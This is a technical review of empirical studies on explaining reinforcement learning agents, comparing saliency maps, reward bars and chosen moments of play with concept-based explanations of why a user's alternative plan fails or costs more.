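The second test used Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man. The score displayed on the screen was often as bright on the map as the player's figure. Since the game is deterministic, an agent could in principle use the score to keep its place in a memorised route. Atrey and colleagues reset the displayed score to zero now and then, replaced it with random numbers, froze it, or made it count down from 3,000. The agent collected different amounts of reward in each case, usually because it died early, but the score's brightness on the map hardly changed. Changes in brightness were only weakly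 correlated with changes in reward (0.041 to 0.274).

The map correctly showed that the score mattered, since altering it affected how the agent played. But it didn't show which alterations would do the most damage, so someone who saw only the maps would have had no reason to expect a randomly changing score to harm its play more than a frozen one.

In the third test, the researchers checked their impression from watching Amidar that enemies were brighter on the saliency map when they were close to the player. Over 1,000 frames, distance and brightness had a statistically significant relation for two of the five enemies, but it was weak and ran in opposite directions. Moving the enemies closer or further away had no detectable effect on their brightness either. Although the researchers knew the maps well, they had seen a pattern that fit a plausible story, in which the agent avoids nearby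 enemies.

Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for exploring ideas about an agent but not for explaining what it does. Their tests involved only two games and no participants, so they show how a map can be misread but not how often ordinary users would misread one. They also show that checking a reading takes a lot of work and requires the ability to change the game, which most people who use an agent don't have.

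### The switch game experiment

Sreedharan and colleagues tested what people learn from a saliency map by having graduate students play the version of the switch game in which a push works only if the switch is on. This is the most direct test of whether a map can replace a stated rule, because the players needed to know the rule and did not know it at the start.

Each student saw only one kind of explanation. Before playing, everyone studied five concepts from the game and took a quiz in which they matched the concepts to new boards. The researchers then asked them to finish the game within three minutes and promised bonuses for the fastest times. Whenever a player tried something the rules did not allow, the attempt ended, an explanation appeared and the player had to start again.

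One group read a statement that named the missing precondition. The other group saw a saliency map and was told that the highlighted parts showed where an AI agent would focus if it were acting on that board. Sreedharan and colleagues made the maps with the blurring method of Greydanus and colleagues, for four boards with the player on each side of the box. The highlighted region always included the switch. In this respect the test was fair, because the rule concerned a single cell, which a map can easily highlight.

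| | Named precondition | Saliency map | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players | 23 | 25 | |
| Average time (seconds) | 43.78 ± 12.59 | 134.24 ± 61.72 | 0.021 |
| Average number of steps | 35.87 ± 9.69 | 52.64 ± 11.11 | 0.038 |

Players with maps took about three times as long as the other group and needed 47% more steps. Dividing average time by average steps gives about 2.6 seconds per step, compared with 1.2 seconds in the other group. Players may have spent the extra time trying to interpret the maps, which would fit the claim by Kambhampati and colleagues that raw signals impose a heavy mental load. But they may also have hesitated because they still didn't know the rule.

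An appendix to the paper labels the ± values for the first group as 95% confidence. If all four values are half the width of a 95% confidence interval, the p-values are about 0.006 for time and 0.02 for steps. Readers could easily mistake the ± values for standard deviations, which would put both p-values far below 0.001, much further from the printed figures, and make the difference between the groups look stronger than it is. The difference is significant under either reading, though neither reproduces the printed p-values.

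On this reading, the times in the map group had a standard deviation of about 150 seconds. That would be impossible if everyone had finished within three minutes, so some players must have taken much longer. A few very slow players could explain much of the difference in average time. The median would have been more informative, and the difference in steps is probably a better guide to how much the explanations mattered.

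Sreedharan and colleagues had 60 responses but discarded 12 because the students did not report looking at the explanation. The rule is reasonable, but it removed a fifth of the sample after the researchers had assigned people to groups. If people were more likely to ignore a confusing picture than a short statement, the remaining players in the two groups may have differed in patience or interest.

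A more serious limitation is that the two explanations differed in content as well as format. The statement specified that the switch had to be on, while the map showed at most that the switch cell mattered to an agent. We therefore can't tell whether the statement helped because words are easier to process than pictures or because it contained the answer.

Two more groups would have helped separate these explanations. One could have read "pay attention to the switch", which gives the location in words but not the rule. The other could have seen pictures of a failed push with the switch off and a successful push with it on, which would convey the rule without words. If the players who saw the pictures had done as well as those who read the precondition, the content would have mattered more than the format.

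A supporter of symbolic explanations could reply that the difference in content is what matters, because a saliency map cannot state a condition. This reply reasonably defends the experiment as a test of saliency maps, but it does not support the broader claim that symbols are easier to process than any raw signal, because other kinds of pictures can convey a rule.

The map also didn't explain why the players' own push had failed, which is what they wanted to know. It showed which parts of the board affected a trained agent's estimate of its future reward, rather than the agent's choice of action. Some of the switch's brightness could have come from the small penalty the agent received for leaving it alone. A map designed to contrast a failed push with a successful one might have been more useful.

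The study also had no group without explanations, so we don't know whether the maps helped a little, did nothing or got in the way. Players could learn something just from failing, since they saw that a push ended the game. No group saw the statement and the map together, though that combination might be best for a player who understands that a switch must be on but hasn't noticed which cell is the switch.

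Finally, the experiment used one small game and one simple rule, and all the players were graduate students. It supports the modest conclusion that people who don't know a rule do better when someone tells them the rule than when a map highlights the place it concerns. This is unsurprising, though a designer might have hoped that highlighting the switch would be enough.

### Maps combined with reward bars

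In *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2020) included one group that saw no explanations and another that saw two kinds of explanation at once. The 124 participants had never taken an AI course and were not studying computer science. They watched an agent play a simple strategy game, where it controls a tank and must choose which of several objects to attack, such as an enemy fort or a friendly city. The agent gains points for damaging enemies and loses them for damaging friends.

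On each of 14 turns, participants predicted what the agent would attack and then saw what it did. Along with the agent's action, one group saw saliency maps, one saw "reward bars", one saw both and one saw neither. At the end, everyone described how the agent made its decisions.

Reward bars show the gains and losses the agent expects from an action. This agent made separate estimates for six kinds of reward, such as damaging an enemy fort or destroying a friendly one, and chose the action with the highest total:

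$$Q(s,a)=\sum_c Q_c(s,a)$$

Here $Q_c(s,a)$ is the agent's estimate of the future reward of type $c$ from taking action $a$ in situation $s$. Each estimate gets its own bar, so a viewer can see that the agent scores one target higher because it predicts destroying a fort there, despite some predicted damage to its friends.

The saliency maps were more informative than most. A program changed one property of one object at a time, for example by turning an enemy into a friend or a big fort into a small one, and recorded how far the estimate moved:

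$$\Delta_u=\left|Q_c(s'_u,a)-Q_c(s,a)\right|$$

where $s'_u$ is the situation with object $u$ changed. There were separate maps for health, size, friend or enemy, fort or city, and tanks. A viewer could therefore see whether a fort mattered because of its size or its health, which an ordinary map leaves open. But the maps still did not show whether a change would raise or lower the estimate.

The researchers scored the final descriptions by whether they contained four basic facts about the agent, including that it tries to maximise its score and prefers to attack enemies. A description with all four earned 100 points, and other remarks could raise or lower the score slightly. People who saw both kinds of explanation scored significantly higher than those who saw neither (p = 0.005), and the printed statistics imply a difference of about 23 points.

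To find out which explanation was responsible, Anderson and colleagues compared everyone who saw reward bars with everyone who did not, and found a significant benefit (p = 0.012). The same comparison for saliency maps was not significant (p = 0.086). The maps may have helped, but the evidence for the bars is stronger.

The bars also revealed things that were not visible on the board. The agent had learned to expect too much damage to its own side, because it had sometimes attacked friends at random during training. Only eight people noticed this, and all of them had seen reward bars. About half of the participants saw the bars, so this would happen by chance roughly 1 time in 250. The maps seemed to help people mainly by making them notice that the agent became reckless when it was about to die. Ten of the 15 people who mentioned this had seen maps, but a split at least this favourable to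 the maps would occur by chance about 15% of the time.

Another habit of the agent puzzled most participants. It ignored enemy tanks unless there was no other enemy to attack, even when a tank was threatening a friendly city. People expected it to protect the city first. The agent probably behaved this way because none of its six kinds of reward was for destroying a tank. A saliency map can show that the tank has little influence, but not that the agent was never rewarded for destroying one. Of the 19 people who correctly predicted one of these choices, 68% had seen reward bars.

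Better descriptions did not reliably lead to better predictions. Each of the four groups, including the one without explanations, was the most accurate on several turns, and no group clearly improved over time. On three turns, the group with both explanations did worst and the group with neither did best. On one of these turns, the agent attacked the enemy with the least health. A participant without explanations predicted the attack for that reason. A participant who had seen both explanations predicted wrongly after trying to weigh the agent's own health, the health of each target, and who was a friend or an enemy.

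People who saw reward bars, with or without maps, reported significantly more mental demand than people who saw only maps (p = 0.007). Those who saw both felt more time pressure than the separate effects of maps and bars would predict. But they had up to four rows of maps to look at, while the group that saw only maps had one, so part of the burden came from the larger number of maps rather than from combining two kinds of explanation.

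The study complicates the argument from mental load, because participants found the saliency maps less mentally demanding than the bars, even though the bars had labels in plain words such as "enemy fort destroyed". An explanation in the user's vocabulary can still be exhausting if it contains 24 numbers, as the full set of bars did. Anderson and colleagues suggest giving explanations on demand, because participants often predicted easy decisions correctly without them.

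Among participants who saw only maps or no explanation, those with experience in engineering or strategy games described the agent better than those without it. This advantage largely disappeared among participants who saw reward bars. One interpretation is that viewers of a map must work out the agent's reasons themselves, which is easier for someone who already knows how such games work.

### Which moments to show

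The participants in that study saw all 14 decisions. When an agent makes thousands of decisions, a person can look at only a small sample, so somebody has to choose which ones to show. *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior* (Huber, Weitz and colleagues, 2020) compared the effect of this choice with the effect of adding saliency maps.

They trained three Pacman agents with different goals. One received the normal rewards, one was rewarded only for eating power pills, and one received an extra penalty when a ghost caught it. The 134 online participants watched short videos of each agent. Some videos showed randomly chosen moments, and others showed moments in which the agent's choice seemed to matter. To find these, a program measured the gap between the agent's estimates for its best and second-best actions:

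$$I(s)=Q(s,a_1)-Q(s,a_2)$$

where $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the actions with the highest and second-highest estimates. The gap should be large at a junction where one path leads to a ghost, and small when two paths are about equally good. The program also skipped moments that resembled ones it had already selected. Each video contained five moments, with a little of the play before and after each.

Half of the groups also saw saliency maps, shown as green highlighting on the videos. The program computed these maps by tracing the chosen action's score back through the network, following only the largest contribution at each step so that the highlighting would concentrate on a few objects.

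Participants first selected up to three objects they thought were most important to each agent's strategy. They gained points for correct objects and lost points for wrong ones. Then, for each of the three possible pairs of agents, they chose which agent they would rather have play for them. The researchers checked whether they had picked the one that scored more in the game.

| Moments in the video | Object score, no maps | Object score, with maps | Better agent chosen, no maps | Better agent chosen, with maps |
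|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.50 | 0.73 | 54% | 65% |
| Important | 2.50 | 2.55 | 70% | 71% |

Showing people important moments rather than random ones helped them identify the right objects, whether or not they also saw saliency maps. It also helped them choose the better agent, although this improvement was significant only without maps. Adding maps did not significantly improve performance on either task. The effect came closest to significance among people who saw random moments and had to choose the better agent (p = 0.062).

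When the moments were chosen at random, people who saw maps did considerably worse at selecting objects. Huber and colleagues had predicted an improvement and tested only for that (p = 0.965), so a test for harm would have given a p-value of about 0.04. This unplanned result deserves caution, but maps of uneventful moments may have drawn attention to objects that had little to do with the agent's goals.

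The maps may have helped in a way that the choice of objects did not measure. Among people who saw important moments, those with maps wrote somewhat better descriptions of the agents' strategies (2.13 points compared with 1.50, p = 0.088). They mentioned more often that the agent paid attention to the area around Pacman. This is useful to know, but it concerns the information the agent used, not its goals. People learned more about the agents' goals from well-chosen moments of play than from the maps.

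Most participants hardly used the maps. When they explained their answers, they usually referred to how the agent played, and fewer than a third of the explanations mentioned the maps' green highlighting. One participant complained the green area was hard to see, and another said it took some learning. A map in a video also changes constantly, while people in most studies of image classifiers could look at a still picture for as long as they liked.

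In pilot studies, some participants drew the wrong conclusion from the maps. They thought an agent was good if its attention was spread over the screen, because it seemed to be considering more information, when it had not yet learned what was important. To correct this mistake, a person would have to know something about how agents learn, which the map doesn't show. The maps also varied little with the action they were supposed to explain, so viewers could not have learned much from them about why the agent turned left rather than right.

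Saliency maps seem more useful when an agent's fault has a visible location. Greydanus and colleagues trained agents on Atari games with added "hint" pixels, which the agents could rely on without learning to play properly. Anderson and colleagues report that maps helped people without AI expertise detect this, because they showed the agent focusing on the hint and ignoring the rest of the game. As with the husky classifier that relied on snow, the viewer can see what is wrong without working out a strategy.

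### Following advice in a taxi game

People sometimes watch an agent to decide whether to take its advice. Schleibaum, Feng and colleagues designed explanations for this purpose in *ADESSE* and tested them in a game about a taxi driver. The city is a 20-by-20 grid. At each step, which represents ten minutes, the agent predicts how many people will request a taxi in each cell and recommends where to drive. The driver earns 10 points for dropping off a passenger and loses 1 point for each step without one.

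A good recommendation may therefore make no sense to a driver who considers only their current position. The driver may have to cross several empty cells to reach an area where the agent predicts passengers later. An explanation has to show this expected demand, or the driver may give up and stay where they are.

Schleibaum and colleagues used LIME as a baseline. It produced five saliency maps at every step, one for each kind of input, and they expected this to overwhelm people.

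Their own explanation has three parts. It lists the inputs that contributed most to the predicted number of requests at locations the driver selects. A heatmap shows how promising each cell is, and arrows over it show what the agent would recommend from every cell. Darker arrows mark cells where the choice matters more. The driver can follow the arrows to see where the next few steps would lead.

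The colours of this heatmap have a meaning outside the agent. For cells with at least one available taxi, they are based on

$$0.75\,\frac{\text{requests}}{\text{taxis}}+0.25\,\frac{\text{requests}}{\text{average requests per cell}}$$

so a high value means that many people want a taxi and few taxis are available. In a saliency map, a high value would mean only that a cell had a large influence on the agent's advice.

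People who saw this explanation earned more in the game, chose their actions faster and were more satisfied than people who saw the LIME maps. This is further evidence that saliency maps are a poor way to explain a plan, but the two conditions differed in almost everything, including the number of pictures, the use of text and the amount of information about future steps. The arrows alone might account for much of the benefit, because a driver can follow them without understanding why they point that way.

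A meaningful heatmap can also mislead. The formula assigns zero to any cell without an available taxi, even if people are waiting there. A driver might think such a cell is the best place to go because there is no competition, but the map would colour it as one of the least promising. The driver might still get there by following the arrows, because the agent bases its advice on the predicted requests and available taxis, not the colours. An experiment that gave some people only the arrows and others only the heatmap would show which of the two they were relying on.

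## Explaining a decision with conditions and costs in the user's own terms

A taxi driver who ignores an agent's advice usually has an alternative in mind, such as waiting at the station, and wants to know what is wrong with it. Sreedharan and colleagues designed a method that takes the user's alternative, called the foil, and identifies either a condition it violates or a cost it would incur. This method produced the short statements that beat saliency maps in the timed switch game experiment.

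*BXRL* (2026), a paper on explaining reinforcement learning agents, points out that the same fact has different explanations for different foils. If the user expected a Sokoban agent to push the box at once, the switch rule explains why it walked to the switch. If the user expected it to take a different route to the switch, the lengths of the two routes explain its choice.

### From a foil to a reason

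The method needs a plan, a foil, a simulator and a set of concepts. The plan is a sequence of actions that reaches the goal, and the foil is an alternative sequence that the user proposes. The simulator is a program that takes a state of the task and an action, and returns either the next state and the cost or a message that the action failed. It may be a game engine or a neural network trained to predict what happens next, as long as the system can try out actions in it. Each concept is a statement that is true or false of a state, such as "the switch is on", and comes with a classifier, a small program that checks whether the statement is true.

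Sreedharan and colleagues use the example of Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game where the player moves a character through rooms full of traps. In the first room, the agent plans to climb down to the lowest platform, jump over a skull and go on to the key, at a total cost of 20. A user might ask why the character doesn't just walk left through the skull. Another might suggest attacking the skull, an action the researchers invented for the example. Running both alternatives in the simulator shows that walking into the skull kills the character and that attacking it costs far more than 20.

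The agent may represent the game state as 256 bytes of memory, which would mean nothing to the user. A recording of the character's death would show that the foil fails, but not necessarily why. The method produces statements such as "you can move left only if there is no skull on your left" or "attacking with a skull on your left costs at least 500".

Some foils break no rule but never reach the goal. To handle them, the program adds an imaginary last action that works only in goal states and explains why that action fails. If the foil is as good as the plan, the program can adopt it.

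The user hears about only one missing precondition, for the first action that fails. Sreedharan and colleagues justify this with social science research, which found that good explanations are selective. But an action may fail for several reasons. If the switch is off and a wall also blocks the box, a player who hears only about the switch could make the whole detour and find that the box still doesn't move.

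### A local model made of concepts

Planning researchers describe a task by listing the preconditions, effects and cost of each action. Sreedharan and colleagues want a description of this kind in the user's concepts, but it only has to be accurate near the plan and the foil. Let $\mathbb{C}(s)$ be the set of concepts that are true in state $s$, and let $T(s,a)$ be the state the simulator returns after action $a$. A symbolic model is a local approximation of the simulator for a set of states $\hat S$ if, for every state $s$ in $\hat S$ and every action $a$,

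$$a^{\mathbb{C}}\big(\mathbb{C}(s)\big)=\mathbb{C}\big(T(s,a)\big)\qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{cost}^{\mathbb{C}}\big(\mathbb{C}(s),a\big)=\text{cost}(s,a)$$

The superscript marks the symbolic model's version of the action and its cost.

Suppose the player steps onto the switch. We could run the simulator and check which concepts are true on the new board, or we could take the list of concepts that were true before and apply the symbolic model's effect, "the switch is now on". The first equation requires both methods to give the same list, and any action that fails in the simulator to fail in the symbolic model too. The second requires the simulator and the symbolic model to agree on the action's cost.

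The program stays near the plan and the foil by taking random walks of limited length from the states they pass through. This can make explanations shorter. Sreedharan and Kambhampati, in *Leveraging PDDL to Make Inscrutable Agents Interpretable*, give the full rule for moving left as "not next to skull or has sword". The character can't get a sword in the first room, so the rule there shrinks to "not next to skull". The shorter rule is easier to remember, but a player who carries it into later rooms will run from skulls he could fight. Such an explanation should therefore specify where it applies.

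Sreedharan and colleagues prove that a local approximation always exists if there are finitely many states and actions. But their proof uses a separate concept for every state, and an explanation that only names the state would not help anyone. Whether a good approximation exists in words that people use depends on the task.

The method also assumes that a precondition is a list of concepts that must all be true. These can include compound concepts, such as "not next to skull or has sword", and negations, such as "the switch is off". The program can compute both from the classifiers for their parts, without any more work from the user.

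### Finding the missing precondition

If a push works while a concept is false, that concept can't be a precondition of pushing. Using only this fact, the search starts with the concepts that were false when the push failed and eliminates any that are also false in some state where a push works.

Suppose a push fails in the switch game, and three concepts are false at that point: "the switch is on," "the player is standing on a pink cell," and "the box is near a wall." The program then samples states until it finds some where the push works.

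| Observation | Which of the three concepts are true | Remaining candidates |
|---|---|---|
| The push fails | None | Switch on, player on pink cell, box near wall |
| A push works | Switch on, box near wall | Switch on, box near wall |
| Another push works | Switch on | Switch on |

The program can now tell the player that the push failed because the switch was off. More failed pushes would not have helped it identify this cause, because a push can fail for another reason, such as a wall behind the box.

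Now suppose the level has a second switch that also unlocks the box, but the system has no concept for it. The program may eventually sample a push that works with only the second switch on, which eliminates "switch on" and leaves no candidates. The empty list indicates that the vocabulary is incomplete, so the system can ask the user for another concept instead of giving a wrong explanation.

The search depends on variety among the states where the action works. If the box happened to be near a wall in all of them, the search would keep "box near wall" as well as "switch on", and the program would have no logical basis for choosing between them.

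### How much confidence the last candidate deserves

A concept may survive because it is a precondition or because it is nearly always true. To tell these cases apart, Sreedharan and colleagues compute a probability. Let $p$ be the probability, before any sampling, that the concept is a precondition, and let $q$ be the share of all states in which it is true. A precondition is true in every state where the action works. They assume that any other concept is true in such a state with probability $q$. If the classifiers make no mistakes and the samples are independent, the probability that the concept is a precondition after $n$ working states in which it was true is

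$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)\,q^n}$$

A rare concept needs fewer working states to support it than a common one. With $p=0.5$ and $q=0.2$, three working states raise the probability to 0.99. If the concept is true in 90% of all states ($q=0.9$), ten working states raise it only to 0.74, because an irrelevant concept that common would be true in all ten about a third of the time.

This explains why, for one foil in the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, the program found the right precondition but gave it a probability of only 0.511. The preconditions in this room were negations, such as "not on the rope", and the character is rarely on the rope. The original concepts were true in between 0.05% and 20.6% of sampled states, so the negation of the rarest is true in 99.95%. Sreedharan and colleagues do not report the prior. If it was 0.5 and the precondition was true in 99.95% of states, 88 working states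 would give 0.511, and 500 would give only 0.56.

The paper gives 0.511 as the lowest confidence, but an appendix gives an average of 0.504 for the three foils in that room. The two figures can't both be right, but either way the confidence was barely above one half. It was 0.86 for a foil in another room, which involved a less common concept.

The formula evaluates each concept separately, so the low figure also doesn't reflect that all the other candidates had dropped out after about 100 samples. If the vocabulary is complete, the missing precondition must be on the list, so the last candidate is right however common it is.

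This matters when the system decides whether to show an explanation. Sreedharan and colleagues suggest setting the minimum probability for showing one by weighing the harm a wrong explanation would do. If a wrong explanation does four times as much harm as a right one does good, the system should show only explanations with a probability above 0.8. At that threshold, it would have withheld the correct explanations for the first room of Montezuma's Revenge.

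### When a classifier is wrong

Strict elimination is too harsh when classifiers are imperfect. A classifier that is right 99.5% of the time has a 63% chance of misclassifying at least one of 200 working states. A single false report that the switch is off would eliminate the true precondition. The program might then have no candidates left and wrongly prompt the user for a new concept. Sreedharan and colleagues saw this happen with some of their less accurate classifiers.

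They therefore lowered a concept's probability after a negative reading instead of eliminating it at once, and dropped the concept only when its probability fell below 0.01. An early error can still eliminate a concept permanently. Suppose the switch is on in half of all states and the prior is 0.5. If the first reading is a false "off" from the 99.5% classifier, the probability falls to just under 0.01, and the concept is dropped. If the same mistake comes after three correct readings, the probability falls only to about 0.07, and further correct readings can restore it.

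The calculation assumes that the classifier's estimate of its reliability is accurate. It also helps most when errors are random. If a classifier always misread the switch when the player stood next to it, the program would count each repeated mistake as new evidence.

### Finding a cost that rules out the foil

Some foils work but are more expensive than the plan. The program could list the cost of every action, but this would not tell the user why some of them are high. Sreedharan and colleagues instead give a lower limit on an action's cost when certain concepts are true:

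$$\text{cost}^{\text{abs}}(\{c_1,\dots,c_k\},a)=\min\{\text{cost}^{\mathbb{C}}(s,a)\;:\;c_1,\dots,c_k\text{ are all true in }s\}$$

The abstract cost function gives the lowest cost of an action among the states where a given condition holds. In the version of the switch game where a push costs 10 with the switch off and 1 with it on, the abstract cost of pushing with the switch off is 10. The abstract cost of pushing with the box near a wall is 1, because the switch is on for some of those pushes.

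Suppose the agent's plan includes a detour to the switch and costs 12, while the user's foil consists of two moves and two pushes with the switch off. At each step of the foil, the program selects the true concept with the highest abstract cost for that action. "Switch off" gives 10 for each push, and every concept gives 1 for each move. The foil therefore costs at least 22, more than the plan's 12, so the search can stop. The user learns that a push costs at least 10 when the switch is off.

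If single concepts don't raise the total above the cost of the plan, the program allows two concepts per action, then three, and so on. This may be necessary if a push has a high cost only when the switch is off and the box is near a wall. The number of combinations grows quickly. With 18 concepts and their negations, 18 statements are true on any board, and they form 153 pairs and 816 groups of three. Sreedharan and colleagues say their search isn't guaranteed to find the shortest explanation, but it was good enough for the cases they tried.

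The program estimates the lowest cost from samples, so any error makes the estimate too high. If it samples a rare concept twice, both times with the switch off, it will estimate that pushes cost at least 10 whenever that concept is true. Sampling errors therefore make the foil look worse than it is, which favours the agent's plan.

The confidence calculation guards against this. It is the same as for preconditions, except that $q$ is now the share of all executions of the action that cost at least the stated amount. If half of all pushes cost 10 and the prior is 0.5, ten such pushes in a row raise the probability to 0.999. The average confidence was 0.9996 in one Sokoban variant and 0.998 in the other.

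### Where the concepts came from

Sreedharan and colleagues tested the method on four foils from Montezuma's Revenge, on both versions of the switch game, and on a Sokoban variant in which pushing the box from certain pink cells costs 10. The search found the expected precondition or cost every time. They produced the foils themselves by playing the games.

| Game | Who supplied the concepts | Concepts used, before adding negations | Average classifier accuracy |
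|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | The researchers | 10 per room | 99.72% |
| Switch game | Six students, who gave 25 | 18 | 99.46% |
| Pink-cell game | Seven students, who gave 38 | 32 | 99.34% |

The Sokoban results are more informative about vocabulary than the Montezuma's Revenge results, because the researchers chose the Montezuma's Revenge concepts knowing which foils the system would have to explain. The Sokoban concepts came from students who were unfamiliar with the research. The students saw three example concepts from Pac-Man, played Sokoban in a web browser and then described what they thought was relevant to particular actions. The researchers merged duplicates, left out answers that described a strategy instead of a state, and removed two concepts from each list because they couldn't understand them.

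They then kept only the concepts that had more than ten positive examples in the sampled states, the minimum for training a classifier. This is practical, but frequency is a poor guide to importance, because a rare condition may be the one that makes a user's plan fail.

The accuracy figures make the classifiers look better than they are. The Montezuma's Revenge classifiers had two negative examples for every positive one, so a program that always answered "false" would have scored about 67%. In the Sokoban games, each concept had around 200 positive examples on average, and every other sampled state was used as a negative example. A classifier for a rare concept could therefore score well while missing many of the positive examples.

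Short scripts could label the examples because the game's data records whether the switch is on. For Montezuma's Revenge, they supplied about 1,800 labelled states per concept. A hospital or warehouse has no such scripts, and no single user would label 18,000 states to describe one room.

Sreedharan and colleagues suggest sharing the work by building a database of common concepts for each field, as other researchers did for medical images. Kambhampati and colleagues think existing programs that recognise objects and their relations may be enough for everyday scenes, since people largely agree on what common objects such as chairs are. Specialised terms would still need their own examples, preferably from the people who use them.

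A shared database would also help players who can't supply the relevant concept themselves. A player who lists "the switch is on" as relevant to pushing has already guessed much of the rule, but the player who most needs the explanation may never have thought of the switch. The system can help that player only if someone else has supplied the concept and he understands it when he sees it.

Newer methods may need fewer labels. *Neurosymbolic Action Model Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) describes how to learn preconditions and effects from a sequence of images and actions in which only the final state has a full symbolic description. This would remove most of the labelling, but someone would still have to choose the symbols and describe the final states.

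### Which explanations people chose

Sreedharan and colleagues tested whether people want this kind of explanation by showing students a plan, a foil and two explanations, and asking which explanation was more useful. For foils that failed, one explanation showed which action couldn't be carried out and in what state, and the other gave the missing precondition. For high-cost foils, one explanation listed the exact cost of each action, and the other related the costs to concepts.

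Of the 20 people who judged failed foils, 19 chose the version with the precondition. For expensive foils, 16 of 20 chose the version with concepts according to the main results, but 14 according to an appendix. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated the completeness of the explanation they chose at about 3.5 on average for preconditions and 3.2 for costs. The few participants who said what was missing generally wanted to know more about how the task works, such as which actions would have been possible.

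The result for preconditions is not very surprising, because the alternative gave no reason. A player who asks why he can't push the box learns little from hearing that he can't push it. The result for costs is more interesting. Most people preferred to know what made the actions costly, even though that version gave only lower limits on the costs. The plain list gave exact figures, which were enough to show that the foil had a higher cost.

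All the participants were students. They judged only correct explanations, so the study doesn't show whether people would notice a wrong one. Someone told incorrectly that a push failed because the box was near a wall might find that explanation just as useful as the true one.

### Correlated concepts

The confidence formula assumes that irrelevant concepts are as common in states where the action works as they are elsewhere. This fails when an irrelevant concept tends to accompany a real precondition. Suppose a board feature is present in half of all states but in 95% of those where the switch is on. If the feature starts with a 0.5 probability of being a precondition, the formula raises that to 0.999 after ten successful pushes with the feature present. Using the correct rate of 95% gives 0.63.

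Sreedharan and colleagues checked this assumption in the switch game. A concept's frequency in states where an action worked differed from its overall frequency by at most 0.018. The corresponding assumption for costs held less well. The share of expensive pushes differed by up to about 0.11 between states with a certain concept and states in general. In the pink-cell game, they left out all concepts about pink cells because these were closely correlated with the concept that determined the cost. This is understandable, but the program is most likely to confuse those concepts with the right one.

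The full method can adjust for the other concepts that are true in a state. In the experiments, however, the researchers simplified the calculation by treating all concepts as independent, although they had noticed that many of the students' concepts overlapped or meant the same thing.

Confusing the switch's colour with its state is sometimes harmless. If the switch cell is pink whenever the switch is on, a player who hears that the cell must be pink will do the right thing. The mistake matters when the colour no longer matches the state, for example in a level where somebody has painted the switch another colour.

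### Explanations that suit the user's expectations

Sreedharan and colleagues warn that explanations built from the user's own concepts can easily reinforce confirmation bias. For example, a player convinced that boxes get stuck near walls might supply the concept "box away from walls" and never mention a switch. If the program samples only a few successful pushes, all in the middle of the board, it won't rule out his concept, and the explanation will confirm his theory.

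More sampling would usually correct this, and a confidence threshold would stop the system from answering too early. But sampling only near the plan and the foil could preserve the error. If that part of the level has no wall, the program will never sample a successful push beside one. With a prior of 0.5, a common concept like this would at least get a low confidence.

The method also explains the task rather than the agent. Sreedharan and Kambhampati distinguish a preference account, which explains why one plan is better than another, from a process account, which explains how the system reached its decision. The searches produce preference accounts, so they would give the same answer whether the agent found its plan by trial and error, careful reasoning or luck.

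An accurate statement about pushing could therefore make the agent seem to understand a rule it ignores. The risk grows if the simulator is a learned network, which may wrongly predict that a push will fail. The program may then find a plausible precondition for a failure that would never happen.

The basic method doesn't fit some tasks. A classifier that uses only the current state can't detect a reason in the past, such as the queue the taxi agent saw earlier. Sreedharan and colleagues propose classifiers that use the history of states and actions instead. For tasks that involve chance, they suggest running the foil several times and explaining its worst, best or most likely outcome. They didn't test either extension.

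### Reasons for which people have no word

When the vocabulary is incomplete, asking the user for more concepts in general is inefficient, because most of the answers will be irrelevant. In their book, Sreedharan and colleagues suggest showing the user two states, one where the action fails and one where it works. The user names a concept that is true only in the second. The system then shows more states where the action works and asks whether the concept is true in each. If it is false in any of them, the user has to find another concept.

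In the switch game, a good pair would be two boards that are identical except for the switch. Similar states leave the user fewer differences to consider, and a saliency map could narrow them further. The program then checks whether the user's guess was right. Sreedharan and Kambhampati still describe directed ways of acquiring concepts as an open problem.

Comparing states won't help if the agent relies on a pattern nobody has named. Kambhampati and colleagues suggest teaching people such concepts with methods borrowed from tutoring software. They use the term "vocabulary reconciliation" for adding concepts to the system's vocabulary, teaching new ones to the user, and correcting cases where the two use a word differently.

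Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that existing words are not enough to understand AI systems. They propose inventing words for human concepts that machines should learn and for machine concepts that people should learn. A good new word, in their view, should be general enough to use in many situations but specific enough to convey something precise. As a demonstration, they taught a language model one new word that controls the length of its answers and another that makes them more varied.

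People already understand length and variety, so the demonstration is mainly evidence that a machine can learn a new word from people. Teaching people a machine's concept is probably harder. A new word for a chess pattern is useful only if players can learn to recognise the pattern, which may take as much practice as any other implicit skill.

### Explanation as model reconciliation

A missing precondition is one example of a difference between what the user believes about a task and what the system has in its model. Sreedharan and colleagues treat explanation in general as closing such gaps, which they call model reconciliation. Let $\mathcal{M}^R$ be the robot's model of the task and $\mathcal{M}^R_h$ the model the user thinks the robot has. The robot's plan $\pi$ is the cheapest in $\mathcal{M}^R$ but may look foolish in $\mathcal{M}^R_h$. An explanation is a set of corrections $\mathcal{E}$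 that makes $\pi$ the cheapest plan in the user's model too:

$$\text{cost}\big(\pi,\ \mathcal{M}^R_h+\mathcal{E}\big)=\min_{\pi'}\ \text{cost}\big(\pi',\ \mathcal{M}^R_h+\mathcal{E}\big)$$

One example is Fetch, a wheeled robot with one arm, which must tuck in the arm and lower its torso before it moves, or it may topple over. Tucking the arm also lowers the torso. To deliver a block, the robot picks it up, tucks its arm, drives and puts the block down. A user who knows none of this sees no point in tucking. Telling the user that the robot can move only with its arm tucked is enough to make the plan seem reasonable.

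But this explanation can fail if the user later learns that the torso must also be low and still doesn't know that tucking lowers it. He will then expect a separate crouching action, and the robot's plan will look wrong again. The robot could instead have explained that moving requires a low torso and that tucking lowers it. That explanation is longer and harder to take in, but with it the plan would have made sense whatever else the user learned about the robot's model. Listing every difference between the models would also achieve this, but most of the list would have nothing to do with the plan.

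Sreedharan and colleagues describe their concept-based method as a special case of model reconciliation in which the user's model is empty. The system doesn't need to know what the user believes, because the user proposes an alternative, called a foil, and the system only has to refute it. Full reconciliation can explain a plan to someone who has no alternative in mind, but it needs an estimate of the user's model. The version with Fetch also assumes that people would always choose the lowest-cost plan given their beliefs, which Sreedharan and colleagues concede isn't necessarily true.

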